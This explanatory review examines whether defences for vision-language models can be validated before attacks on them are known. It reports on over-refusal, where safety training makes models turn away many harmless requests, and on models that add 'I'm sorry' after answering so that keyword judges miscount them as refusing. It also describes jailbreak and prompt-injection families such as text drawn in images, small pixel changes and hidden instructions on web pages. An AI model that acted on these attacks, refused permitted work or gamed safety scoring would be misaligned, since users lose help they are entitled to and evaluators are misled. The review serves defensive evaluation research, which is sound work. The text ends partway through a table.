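# Can defences for vision-language models be validated before the attacks on them are known?

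## Vision-language models, their attacks and defences, and what early validation means

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes text and images as input and produces text. People use VLMs to ask questions about photographs, charts and scanned documents. Developers also build them into agents, programs that process web pages or screenshots and act on a user's behalf. Most developers train their models to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that a user uses to get such help anyway. A prompt injection is an instruction, hidden in material the model processes such as a web page or an image, that makes the model act against its user's wishes. A defence is any measure meant to stop either kind of attack.

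Researchers usually test a defence by running published attacks against it and counting how many succeed, but people who attack the deployed system can use different attacks. Early validation means trying to find out how well a defence will hold before anyone knows the attacks it will face. How far that is possible depends on how the models work, what attackers can change, and what exactly the defender claims.

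### How an image enters the model

Most VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a small network called the connector, and a language model. In the notation of *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), the encoder turns an image of H × W pixels, with three colour values each, into a sequence of L vectors (lists of numbers). The connector maps each of these into the space of the language model's own word vectors, so that the language model can process image and text together to produce the answer. In the Qwen 2.5 VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors are placed beside the word vectors in the language model's context.

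The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a recent model of this design. Its default encoder has about 400 million parameters, and its connector merges each 2 × 2 block of visual vectors into one. The team first trained only the connector, then all three parts together. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model on which researchers have tested many defences, has the same layout. According to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), its encoder takes images of 336 × 336 pixels and its connector has two layers.

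Some newer models drop the encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained models with and without an encoder on the same data and found that the encoder-free models needed more computation to reach the same loss on images. From fitted curves, they predict that the gap closes at around 10²² training operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) also reports that encoder-free models were worse at visual understanding, even when both kinds had the same total number of parameters. Defences that work by strengthening the encoder cannot be applied to encoder-free models.

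An attacker has far more possible images to choose from than sentences. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for MiniGPT-4, a VLM in which a 224 × 224 image takes up 32 tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. The image has 150,528 colour values with 256 possible settings each, so there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images. A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has at most 10¹²⁸ versions.

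Pixel values are also nearly continuous, which may matter more than the raw count. An attacker with white-box access, who sees the model's weights and internal states, can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. Text cannot be adjusted this gradually, because there are no intermediate values between two words. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs and cannot make the calculation on the target itself, but may still be able to use transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was built against.

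### What attackers vary

Surveys sort attacks by the attacker's goal or access. Sorting them by what the attacker varies is more useful for validation, since that is what a test can cover or miss. An attack family here is a group of attacks that work the same way.

In one well-known family of attacks, the attacker draws the harmful wording inside the image and keeps the written prompt neutral. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a toolbox of 13 attacks and 15 defences, attributes the success of these attacks to the fact that developers do most safety training on text, while the drawn words reach the model through the image encoder. Other attackers use a generated scene instead of words, such as a picture of the dangerous object that the question concerns. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the image shows an invented high-risk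 character and the text asks the model to play that part.

Small pixel changes leave the picture looking ordinary to a person. Researchers usually cap the change to any single colour value, often at 8/255 (eight steps on a scale of 255). Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, conclude that such changes work mainly by distorting the encoder's visual vectors before the language model processes them. Visible changes can work too. Jia and colleagues include attacks that shuffle a picture or combine it with distracting ones, so that it no longer resembles the images in the model's safety training.

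An attacker may also hide harmful intent by splitting it between text and image, so that a filter checking either one alone misses it, or by spreading it over several turns of conversation. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) covers two multi-turn patterns: dialogues that begin harmlessly and escalate, and dialogues that switch context. It pairs each unsafe dialogue with a safe one that has the same scene but a different user intent, which makes it harder for a defence to score well by refusing everything on a sensitive subject.

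In prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker controls only something that an agent will come across, such as a web page. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which attacks that changed fewer than 5% of a web page's pixels succeeded against visual web agents 67% of the time. Letting the agents reflect or search through more options raised the attacks' success rate in some configurations.

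That experiment belongs to two families, pixel changes and injection, and such overlaps are common. The list of families therefore records the directions researchers have explored so far, and the next attack may not fit any of them. Researchers have also explored these directions unevenly. Of the 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities tabulated in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), 58 involved images or video, 36 assumed black-box access and 16 assumed white-box access.

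### Where defences act

Safety training changes the model's weights. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of safe and unsafe image-text pairs, or train it to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews both methods and several that don't change the weights. The easiest of the latter to apply is a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's input. Developers can use it to tell the model to check images for harmful content before it answers.

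Developers train a hardened encoder on deliberately perturbed images so that small pixel changes no longer distort its output much. Earlier work kept such encoders close to the original so that they would fit existing models. Malik and colleagues dropped that constraint and trained the rest of the model around the hardened encoder. Under strong attacks, their models scored 28 points higher on average on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, and 11.7% higher in question-answering accuracy than models with constrained encoders. They also produced much less toxic text under white-box image jailbreaks, although the training had included no jailbreaks. This is encouraging evidence that the protection carries over to attacks with a different goal, but both kinds of attack relied on small pixel changes. Jain and colleagues note that such hardening does little against attacks that do not depend on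 fragile pixel noise. Text drawn in an image is one of these, because an encoder is supposed to represent the drawn words correctly.

Detectors are classifiers that flag suspicious material. An input detector checks the request before the model answers, and an output detector checks the answer before the user receives it. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 general models and dedicated detectors on a collection that includes 22 kinds of jailbreak. The dedicated detectors still had trouble with intent concealed across text and image. Detectors also raised many false alarms when the researchers paired harmless pictures with wording typical of jailbreaks, and when they replaced the content of unsafe inputs with blanks. Some of the detectors' apparent skill therefore probably comes from surface patterns in known attacks, which a new attack may not share.

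Other detectors use the model's internal states, the vectors it computes while producing an answer. HiddenDetect, which Jia and colleagues include in their toolbox, compares these vectors with a direction associated with refusal and flags the prompt when the match is strong. Such detectors are natural candidates for use against unknown attacks because a harmful request may produce a recognisable pattern in these vectors whatever its form.

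Published research is of limited help in judging that hope. Li and colleagues observe that researchers evaluate many defences under fixed assumptions about the threat, without an adaptive attacker (one who knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it).

### Counting successes and false alarms

Four measures recur in this literature, and one invented example can define them all. A tester disguises each of 20 harmful requests in five ways, which gives 100 attack inputs, and adds 200 harmless inputs. An input detector checks each input before it reaches a VLM, which can also refuse on its own.

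| | Detector flags it | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack inputs | 90 | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 10 | 6 | 184 | 200 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the attack works. Here, six of 100 attempts succeeded, so the ASR per attempt is 6%. If those six successes fell on five of the 20 requests, the ASR per request is 25%. Both figures are correct, and readers can't tell which one a report means unless it states the denominator.

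The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags as attacks, here 10 out of 200, or 5%. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that either the detector or the model turns away, here 16 out of 200, or 8%. At a false positive rate of 5%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would flag 50,000 of them.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an input counts as an attack. AUROC measures how well the scores separate attacks from harmless inputs without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless inputs score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12,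 or about 0.92. A threshold of 0.5 would catch two of the three attacks and a threshold of 0.35 would catch all three, with one false alarm either way. A high AUROC therefore means that a good threshold may exist, but the operator may not have found it, and it may not work for attacks whose scores fall in a different range.

ASR also counts a vague reply and a detailed, dangerous one as equal successes. To address this weakness, Jia and colleagues score each response for how harmful it is, how well it matches the request and how much detail it gives.

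### Risk under a threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. All three affect what a test result means. For example, Malik and colleagues found that randomly transforming the image when the model is used raised an unprotected model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of hardened models. In that test, the attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the transformations. The result therefore does not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who did.

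Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give the part about permitted changes a mathematical form. For each input x, the threat model N specifies a set N(x) of all the versions the attacker may submit, including x itself. The adversarial risk of a model f is

$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here y is the correct response and ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's response is. The formula takes the loss on the worst permitted version of each input and averages it over inputs. For jailbreaks, x ranges over harmful requests, and the loss is 1 if the model gives harmful help and 0 otherwise. The adversarial risk is then the share of harmful requests for which at least one permitted version gets harmful help.

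The 25% in the example is a lower bound on the true worst case for those 20 requests, because the tester tried only five versions of each and N(x) may contain more than anyone could ever try. The attacker's knowledge and budget do not appear in the formula, but they determine how close a real attacker comes to the maximum.

Now let S be the threat model that the defender planned for, and T a larger one, so that S(x) is contained in T(x) for every x. Whatever the attacker could do under S remains available under T. The maximum over T(x) is therefore at least as large as the maximum over S(x), for each input, and averaging preserves the inequality:

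$$L_T(f) \ge L_S(f).$$

Dai and colleagues call T an unforeseen adversary when it is strictly larger than S. If the real attacker stays inside S, a low risk under S guarantees a low risk under T.

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the risk under T, as a second invented example shows. Suppose S allows pixel changes of up to 8/255, and these break the defence on 2 of 20 requests, a risk of 0.10. T allows the same changes and also text drawn in the image, which breaks the defence on 9 more requests. The risk under T is 11/20, or 0.55. A defender who had measured only the risk under S would know only that the risk under T was between 0.10 and 1. Early validation is the search for evidence that narrows this range, and its central question is how large L_T(f) − L_S(f) can be.

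In practice the defender does not know L_S(f) exactly either, only an estimate L̂_S(f) from a finite set of inputs. Dai and colleagues split the total shortfall accordingly:

$$L_T(f) - \hat{L}_S(f) = \big[L_T(f) - L_S(f)\big] + \big[L_S(f) - \hat{L}_S(f)\big].$$

More test inputs will usually shrink the second bracket, which is ordinary sampling error, but no amount of testing within S will shrink the first. Computing L̂_S(f) also requires finding the worst version of every input, which testers of real VLMs can seldom do, and the equation leaves out the resulting error.

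Dai and colleagues also derive a limit on the first bracket. They treat the model as a feature extractor followed by a classifier, and show that the difference is small if the features vary little across everything T permits. A defender cannot measure variation under an unknown T, so Dai and colleagues assume it is tied to the variation under S. In their experiments on image classifiers, the approach improved resistance to several unforeseen kinds of distortion. The assumption looks much harder to satisfy for a VLM. A useful VLM has to produce different features for different drawn words, so if T includes drawn text, the features vary widely and the limit is too loose to be of much use.

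### Three claims a defence may make

A statement such as "the defence stops text drawn in images" can mean three quite different things.

Validating a defence may mean showing that it stops the particular samples in a test set. This requires a rerun with the samples, the model version and the method of judging answers all on record, and that record fully characterises the samples. "Early" can mean very little here, because nobody can run a sample that does not exist yet. The most a defender can do is finish the design before looking at the samples, so that a good score does not merely reflect tuning to them.

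The claim may instead concern the whole attack family. To test it, researchers need members of the family that were withheld from the defence's training and tuning and that cover the ways in which members differ. With drawn text, these differences include lettering, layout, language and the request itself. The family is fully characterised when researchers know what varies within it, how widely, and which variations affect success. Validation is early if it takes place before then, and it is difficult because nobody can sample fairly from a family whose extent is unknown. Ten thousand inputs made with one published tool may cover only a small part of it. Any early claim about a whole family therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, such as results on other families, and a reason to think those results carry over.

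The most ambitious claim is that the defence stops every attacker within a threat model. This claim concerns the maximum in the formula, so no number of failed attacks can establish it, although failures by skilled adaptive attackers make it more believable. Establishing it requires a certified guarantee, which is a proof that no input change within a stated limit can alter the result. The defender must specify the threat model fully in writing, including the attacker's knowledge, permitted changes and budget, but does not need to know the attacks. A defender could therefore establish this claim before anyone had devised an attack within the limits. However, the guarantee covers only changes within those limits. A cap of 8/255 on the change to each colour value is easy to state precisely, but a guarantee under that cap does not cover a sentence written across the picture in plain black letters.

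## How benchmarks of known attacks overstate a defence

A static benchmark is a fixed set of attack inputs collected before a defence is tested. FigStep, a widely used one, has 500 images in which harmful requests appear as drawn text. Several simple defences bring the ASR on such benchmarks close to zero. This can happen without the model becoming safe, as an invented example shows.

An undefended VLM gives harmful help on 450 of 500 benchmark images with drawn text, an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%. Its developer fine-tunes it on a safety dataset in which most images with drawn text come with a harmful request that the model should refuse. The rule "refuse if the image contains drawn text" fits these examples almost as well as "refuse if the request is harmful", and it may be easier to learn. After training, the model refuses all 500 images. The judge, a program that decides whether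 each attack worked, finds a refusal phrase in every reply and reports an ASR of 0%. The benchmark has no harmless images with drawn text, so the tester never learns that the model now refuses to read out a recipe or a road sign. The benchmark also has no harmful requests in any other form.

If 500 independent attack attempts all fail, the true success rate on images from the same source is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, but that limit does not apply to other kinds of attack.

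### Easy to attack and easy to defend

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why VLMs seemed both easy to attack and easy to defend. They tested six open models released between December 2023 and August 2024. The attack success rate ranged from 32% to 66% on FigStep and from 60% to 87% on MM-SafetyBench. MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 inputs, whose images contain generated scenes, drawn text or both.

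They then gathered published results for two simple defences. Fine-tuning on VLGuard, a dataset of safe and unsafe image-text pairs, reduced LLaVA-1.5-13B's attack success rate (ASR) on FigStep from 92.9% to 0%. AdaShield adds a defensive prompt without changing the model's weights. It reduced CogVLM's ASR from 85.2% to 0% on FigStep and from 83.6% to 1.4% on MM-SafetyBench, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 70.5% to 10.5% on FigStep.

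In these results, the ASR without a defence matters as much as the ASR with one. Undefended LLaVA-1.5-13B has a FigStep ASR of 92.9% in the VLGuard results, 70.5% in the AdaShield results and 53.2% in Guo and colleagues' tests. Differences in prompts, samples or judging can evidently change this baseline by about 40 points.

### Refusing harmless requests

Guo and colleagues also gave the defended models harmless images and a neutral request to describe them. VLGuard training raised the refusal rate on these requests by 56 to 84 percentage points, depending on the model. AdaShield-S, a version of AdaShield with a fixed prompt, raised it by 61 to 97 points. FigStep contains no harmless requests, so testing on it cannot reveal this problem.

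*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-SafetyBench++, which pairs each unsafe request with a safe one, as MTMCS-Bench does for dialogues. The safe version changes the request as little as possible while making its purpose legitimate, so a question about evading taxes becomes one about legal tax planning. LLaVA-1.5-7B with VLGuard training refused 100% of the unsafe requests in all six categories, but it answered only 0% to 4.6% of the safe ones. Over-refusal therefore accounts for nearly all of the model's apparent safety on this test.

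A model can also score well on safety because it has lost the ability to give useful answers. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B whose training was meant to remove harmful knowledge. It responded safely to 99.8% of the FigStep requests, but scored zero on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, where it tended to produce repetitive text.

Breakdowns of that kind show up on ability tests, but over-refusal may not. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that VLGuard training left LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on a standard question-answering test almost unchanged, at 78.2% instead of 78.5%. The trained model refused 4.5% of VLGuard's own harmless questions, but 91.8% after a superficial change of wording. A different superficial change raised the attack success rate on unsafe questions from 0.23% to 55% when the attacker had three attempts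 at each. The researchers traced both effects to words that happened to accompany refusals or answers in the training data. A test that includes harmless questions can therefore still miss over-refusal if they are worded like the training set.

### What the judge counts

A low ASR also depends on the judge. Some researchers search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and others ask a model to classify each reply. Guo and colleagues compared keyword matching with Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, using Cohen's kappa:

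$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each calls a reply safe. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raw agreement can be high by chance alone. If two judges each independently call 90% of replies safe, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa will be 0. Across their tests, Guo and colleagues found values between −0.31 and 0.05.

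They then showed how easily something that isn't a defence can pass for one. They told three VLMs to add "I'm sorry" after answering each question. The attack success rate on FigStep fell from between 46% and 66% to about zero. On MM-Vet, where every question is harmless, the apparent refusal rate rose from 0 to nearly 100%. Yet the accuracy of one model, InternVL2, fell only slightly, so it was still answering the questions.

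The same trick casts some doubt on any over-refusal rate based on keywords. But Zhang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, as their judge and still found severe over-refusal after VLGuard training, so keyword matching alone doesn't explain the problem.

Model-based judges also differ from one another. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran six attacks on six VLMs and scored the replies with both GPT-4 and a classifier from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Averaged over the models, FigStep's ASR was 51.7% with GPT-4 and 25.1% with the classifier. The two scores were much closer for attacks that alter pixels. Weng and colleagues suggest that models often describe the harmful text in a picture without following its instructions, and that only GPT-4 counts this as harmful. The choice of judge also changed which attack ranked first.

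Some low scores reflect poor comprehension. In the same tests, InstructBLIP only repeated the words in the FigStep images and MiniGPT-4 replied that it could not generate images, so both appeared resistant. A developer who replaced either with a model that reads better might lose that resistance.

### Four defences under one procedure

Weng and colleagues also compared four defences, using the same 200 harmful requests and the HarmBench classifier throughout. After VLGuard training, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 was zero for every attack. Training Qwen-VL on the same dataset had little effect, lowering its attack success rate on FigStep only from 42% to 33%, which tests on LLaVA alone would not have shown.

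The other three defences cannot be fully ranked, even under a common procedure, because two of them, AdaShield and CIDER, were not tested on any of the same attacks. Weng and colleagues tested AdaShield only on the attacks it was designed for, which use drawn text or generated scenes, and it left an average ASR of less than 3%. They tested CIDER, which detects pixel changes, only on pixel attacks. They tested JailGuard, which rotates the image and checks whether the model's replies diverge, on all the attacks, and it left average ASRs of 12% to 27%. JailGuard did worse than AdaShield and CIDER on the attacks that each of them was tested on.

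To measure how much the defences impair ordinary use, Weng and colleagues ran MM-Vet, which has a maximum score of 1. JailGuard cut Qwen-VL's score from 0.49 to 0.25. AdaShield cut LLaVA-1.5's from 0.31 to 0.15 but left most other models' scores the same or higher. VLGuard training barely lowered scores, which seems to contradict the refusals that Guo and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Weng and colleagues mixed 5,000 ordinary examples into the training data. Another is that MM-Vet's questions don't resemble safety data, so they may not trigger the refusals. The second reason seems likely to matter, given how little the accuracy test in *Safety Mirage* revealed, so testers need to include harmless requests that look like attacks.

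### Does protection carry over to unseen data?

Guo and colleagues say that existing defences generalise well to jailbreak datasets they have not seen. If so, static benchmarks would be better evidence about future attacks than the results so far suggest. VLGuard training does eliminate successful FigStep attacks, even though the training set contains no FigStep images, but generalisation is not the only possible explanation.

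Over-refusal could explain much of the fall in LLaVA-1.5-13B's ASR on FigStep from 92.9% to 0. After training, refusals of captioning requests rose by between 56% and 84%. If the model had refused FigStep prompts at those rates, its ASR would have fallen only to between 41% and 15%, so it must have refused the FigStep images more readily than harmless photographs. This estimate is rough, because a captioning request is quite unlike a FigStep prompt. It also doesn't show whether the model reacted to the harmful meaning or simply to the presence of drawn text.

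Guo and colleagues report in their overview of the datasets that VLGuard includes images with drawn text. FigStep is therefore a new dataset from an attack family that the training already covered, and success on it is mainly evidence of how well the defence handles drawn text.

Weng and colleagues found that VLGuard training also protected LLaVA against pixel changes, which are not part of the VLGuard data, but the model may have learned to refuse harmful sentences without learning anything about altered images. In those attacks, the harmful request remains in plain text beside the altered image, so the model could have refused on the text alone. The researchers had also prepared most of the altered images on other models, without adapting them to the defence.

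### When the text gives the picture away

Hu and colleagues found that many benchmarks allow this shortcut. They were trying to explain why safety training on text alone seemed to protect VLMs about as well as training on image-text pairs. Their answer is that the written request usually reveals the danger in the picture. For instance, a picture of a gambling scene comes with a question about setting up a gambling site.

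In one test, a safety classifier judged each image-text pair and then the text alone. In FigStep's request set, the classifier called 54.8% of the pairs harmful, and for 54.4% of all pairs it called both the pair and the text alone harmful. The gap between these two percentages was below one percentage point on all four benchmarks examined. A classifier that mostly ignored images would also produce a small gap, so this check is not conclusive on its own.

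Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They fine-tuned the same models on either text alone or image-text pairs and measured the share of safe replies. They also created VLSBench, a benchmark of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text sounds harmless and the danger is clear only with the image. To build the benchmark, they generated harmful questions about dangerous scenes, rewrote them until the wording no longer revealed the danger, and removed pairs that had become safe or whose text and image no longer matched.

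| Model and safety training | FigStep requests | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, image-text pairs | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, image-text pairs | 100% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

Text-only training does about as well as training on image-text pairs on the two older benchmarks, but on VLSBench it scores 7 points lower for LLaVA and 11 points lower for Qwen2-VL. Scores differ more between benchmarks than between training methods. LLaVA trained on image-text pairs appears almost perfectly safe on the older benchmarks but replies safely to about one in five VLSBench requests. VLSBench used a different judge, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points.

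Text-only training raised Qwen2-VL's VLSBench score by 54 points, so training on text can evidently improve how a model handles dangerous images, at least if the model already understands images well. Some of the gain could be over-refusal, which VLSBench has no harmless pairs to check for.

Older benchmarks also differ in how much of the danger is evident from the text alone. Guo and colleagues screened requests with language models that could not see the images. Llama 3.1 8B missed only 0.7% of the harmful requests in VLSafe, which pairs ordinary photographs with openly harmful questions, but 77.7% of those in the drawn-text part of MM-SafetyBench. Adding a written caption of each image lowered the MM-SafetyBench figure to 38.3%.

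### Does the image itself weaken refusal?

Earlier researchers had blamed the weakness of VLMs on fine-tuning, which might make the language model forget its safety training. Guo and colleagues argue that the cause is image input itself. They tested this on VLGuard data that pairs the same safe image with both a harmful and a harmless instruction, so differences between images could not explain the result. For three VLMs, they plotted the final-layer vectors in two dimensions. The original language models clearly separated harmful from harmless instructions. The fine-tuned versions still mostly separated them when given text alone, which counts against forgetting, but the two groups overlapped when the image was included.

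The result is convincing for text-only inputs, but the overlap may have a simpler cause. The researchers averaged the vectors over all text and image positions. An image in LLaVA-1.5 takes up several hundred positions, far more than a short question, and both instructions come with the same image. The average could therefore hide a difference that the model still represents at the text positions.

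Newer evidence suggests that the content of the image matters more than its presence. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the image while keeping the harmful request the same. The average attack success rate was 34.8% without an image. A blank, noisy or nature image added at most 2.2 percentage points, while images relevant to the request added 8 to 13. Images of authorisation documents had the largest effect. Attacks succeeded less often when the instruction was drawn in the image (40.6%) than when it was typed (50.7%), and the difference remained after the researchers excluded replies in which the model had misread the text. However, the effect varied greatly between models. A defence aimed mainly at drawn text may address a weakness that many newer models no longer have.

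### Newer models and defences

The studies by Guo, Hu and Weng and their colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, but more recent results on MM-SafetyBench show the same saturation. *Evolving Contextual Safety* reports that AdaShield reduces the ASR of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 23–33%, depending on the type of image, to 1.2% or less. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) presents a defence that lowers the average ASR of Qwen2-VL-7B from 49.4% to 4.7%. Yet when Zhang and colleagues kept the unsafe requests of MM-SafetyBench and generated better images for them, the ASR rose from 22.7% to 41.0%, which shows that part of the earlier resistance had depended on poor images.

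Their paired requests give a more informative comparison. The ranges below cover six categories of harm.

| Model and defence | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard training | 100% | 0–5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 11–31% | 99–100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AdaShield | 65–89% | 46–97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EchoSafe | 71–96% | 88–98% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, none | 38–80% | 96–100% |
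| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 14–68% | 97–100% |

EchoSafe, Zhang and colleagues' own defence, has the model write a short safety note after each request and retrieve the most relevant notes when a similar request arrives. EchoSafe has the best balance in the table, but its notes come from earlier items in the same benchmark category, and an isolated new attack would have no such earlier items. On another benchmark, MSSBench, EchoSafe lowered the score on safe chat requests from 96.7% to 66.2%. *VSCBench* (2025) likewise found both too few and too many refusals across eleven VLMs, and the methods that corrected this made the models less useful.

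Without any added defence, some newer models refuse far more selectively than the defended models of 2023. In MM-SafetyBench++, GPT-5 refused 86% of the unsafe requests about illegal activity and answered almost all of their safe counterparts, but it refused only 43% of the unsafe requests about sexual content. In the MMJailBench tests, Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.3% for GPT-5 on sexual content and 2.2% overall. The two benchmarks use different requests and different measures, and a reply that isn't a refusal doesn't necessarily give harmful help. GPT-5 also judged its own replies in MMJailBench.

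The other 15 models in MMJailBench had ASRs between 9.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 78.4% (GLM-4.6V), so newer models are not uniformly resistant. Averaged over the models, the most effective way of framing a request had an ASR more than 40 points higher than the least effective way of framing the same request. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that direct text requests succeeded only 3.1% of the time on six multimodal models, while attacks that persisted, revising their approach after each reply, succeeded far more often.

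## Testing the reason a defence should work

Every defence rests on a hypothesis about why attacks succeed. Researchers can test that hypothesis on attacks and harmless inputs they already have. If it holds for a reason that also applies to future attacks, the result is better evidence of how well the defence will work against them than a low ASR on a static benchmark. The hypothesis has to be specific enough that some result would refute it. Researchers have built defences on at least four such hypotheses, some with much stronger evidence than others.

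### Harmful intent leaves traces in the middle layers

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position. According to the first hypothesis, a jailbreak changes the model's answer, but the vectors in the middle layers still show that the request is harmful. If so, a detector that has learned to recognise plain harmful requests from these vectors should also recognise disguised ones, even if the disguise has not been invented yet. The hypothesis would be wrong if a successful attack produced vectors indistinguishable from those of comparable harmless requests.

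Harmful content does at least reach the language model. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave LLaVA-1.5 one of FigStep's images of drawn text. They looked up the word whose vector was closest to the image vector at each of the 576 image positions. These words included "illegal" and "method", although LLaVA could not read the text out when asked. However, a poster warning against an illegal trade would presumably produce the same words, so the result is only weak evidence that the model represents intent.

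HiddenDetect looks for a narrower trace, a resemblance between the internal vectors and words of refusal. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on five attacks. On LLaVA-1.6, its AUROC was above 0.93 for four of them but only 0.45 for MML, an attack that scrambles a request across image and text, which the model has to reconstruct. On Qwen2.5-VL, the AUROC for MML was 0.34. A value below 0.5 means that the attacks usually resembled refusals less than the harmless inputs did. So not every jailbreak leaves a trace of refusal, at least in the layers and words that HiddenDetect uses. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a more varied test set and measured false positive rates for HiddenDetect of 17% on LLaVA-1.6,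 37% on Qwen2.5-VL and 57% on InternVL3.

Liang and colleagues' own detector, Learning to Detect (LoD), assumes less about what the trace looks like. For each layer l, a linear classifier turns the vector at that layer, e^l, into a probability that the input is unsafe:

$$C_l(e^l) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w_l^\top e^l + b_l).$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w_l and the constant b_l using ordinary safe and unsafe inputs, but no attacks. LoD keeps the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate on inputs held out from training and collects those classifiers' probabilities in a vector S.

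The second step uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Liang and colleagues train it only on the vectors S of safe inputs, so it learns to reconstruct the patterns that safe inputs produce. For a new input, the score is the squared difference between S and its reconstruction Ŝ:

$$\delta = \lVert \hat{S} - S \rVert_2^2.$$

LoD flags the input if δ is above a threshold τ. In an invented example with three layers, a harmless input gives S = (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) and the autoencoder returns (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so δ is 0.01. An attack gives S = (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), a pattern absent from the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder returns (0.1, 0.2, 0.2), so δ is 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.30. A threshold of 0.08 separates the two inputs.

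Liang and colleagues trained the classifiers on only 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, with another 100 pairs for validation, and the autoencoder on only 320 safe inputs, with 80 for validation. They then tested LoD on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM against five attacks, three that manipulate the prompt or the picture and two that rely on optimised pixel changes. In all 15 combinations of model and attack, the AUROC was at least 0.9997. The unsafe probabilities of attacked inputs also lay, on average, between those of safe inputs and those of plainly unsafe ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

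### How much of LoD's score comes from its data?

The linear classifier could have scored this high after so little training by using differences between the safe and unsafe examples other than harmfulness. The unsafe texts came from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and the safe ones from GQA, a set of questions about what a picture shows, such as whether a vehicle is large. The two sets therefore also differ in grammar and in the kind of task. Liang and colleagues did remove differences in image source by producing the pictures for both sets with the same image generator.

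The classifiers were already more than 90% accurate at the fourth layer. Liang and colleagues suggest that visual information helps the model form a concept of safety early. A difference in style between the two sources would explain the result just as well, because early layers mostly represent low-level features.

The test data had a similar split. The harmless inputs came from SEED-Bench, another set of questions about pictures, while most of the attacks used requests from MM-SafetyBench. A classifier that merely recognised ordinary picture questions might have done very well. As a partial check, Liang and colleagues replaced SEED-Bench with MM-Vet2, whose tasks are more varied, and kept the same attacks. Their January 2026 revision, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, makes MM-Vet2 the main harmless test set and adds a sixth attack, which presents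 requests as flowcharts. The last row of the table comes from this revision.

| Measure | Harmless inputs | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
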